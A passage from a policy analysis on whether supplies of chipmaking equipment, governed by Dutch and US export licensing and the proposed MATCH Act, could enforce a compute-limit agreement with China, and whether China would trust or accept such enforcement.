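Current rules would let the Dutch and US governments make supply conditional on China's compliance with a compute limit. The Dutch government decides on licences for individual scanners, so it could approve them only while China complied. The US Department of Commerce imposed and lifted the 2025 software ban without any new law. Neither government has tied its licences to a compute limit.

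The April version of the MATCH Act would remove most of this flexibility. It lets officials drop American controls on an ally's exports once that ally has adopted equivalent ones, and requires them to reimpose the controls if the ally weakens its own. It does not let officials relax the controls because China has changed its behaviour. The June version is better suited to a treaty because officials could renew servicing licences each year after a satisfactory inspection, which would preserve some leverage over Chinese compliance. Its sponsors presumably softened the bill to win votes.

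Both versions would expire after five years. If the bill became law this month, the restrictions would end in December 2031. By then China might have replaced ASML's scanners in AI chip production and no longer want much of what the US could offer. Congress could amend the law sooner to carry out a treaty.

#### Whether China would believe the promise

China has good reasons to doubt a promise of continued supply. Foreign governments have restricted more of its imports almost every year since 2022, and each new restriction applied whether or not Chinese companies had followed the earlier ones. A US president could promise to keep licensing exports, but Congress or the next president could reverse that. The defence bill would make such a promise harder to keep by giving Congress power over exports of advanced chips. A promise written into law might be more believable, because a later president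 could not withdraw it alone.

Dutch resistance to the MATCH Act makes continued supply more believable, since it shows that the Netherlands wants to keep selling. The Dutch and Chinese foreign ministers also agreed in November to continue their dialogue on export controls. But China may doubt that a government fighting this hard to protect ASML's sales would stop them after a violation.

An agreement could reassure China by letting its factories keep a reserve of parts. With a six-month reserve, an unjustified cut would do no harm for six months, which would give the governments time to settle the dispute. A cheater could also use the reserve to keep producing for six months after a cut. That delay would be acceptable under a yearly production cap, where violations build up slowly. It would also matter little for a 100-day training run, which a supply cut could not stop anyway.

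Beijing will probably keep replacing foreign equipment whatever it is promised. Conditional supply might slow the replacement by letting factories keep the better foreign machines, but would not stop it.

#### Whether China would accept one-sided enforcement

Under an agreement enforced through chip supplies, only China would face the penalty. The United States makes or buys from allies almost everything its own chip industry needs, so China could not respond to an American violation in the same way. Washington and its allies would also decide when to stop deliveries, so they might accuse China, on weak evidence, of cheating. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese government institute, told the Global Times that the MATCH Act amounts to Washington dictating how sovereign nations regulate business. He would presumably object at least as strongly to a treaty that dictated to China in this way.

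Rare earths could make the agreement more balanced, because China could withhold them if the United States exceeded its own limit. The penalties would still be unequal, because cutting rare-earth supplies would affect car and weapons factories, while rationing memory can target AI chips. Both sides would also need to agree on who decides whether a violation has occurred. China would be more likely to trust a joint inspection body than a vote among its suppliers, but if that body required consensus, each country could block penalties against itself.

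China is therefore unlikely to sign an agreement that openly names foreign suppliers as enforcers. It might sign one that imposes equal limits and inspections on both countries and doesn't mention supplies. Chinese factories would still depend on imports, and Beijing would know that a serious violation could put those imports at risk.
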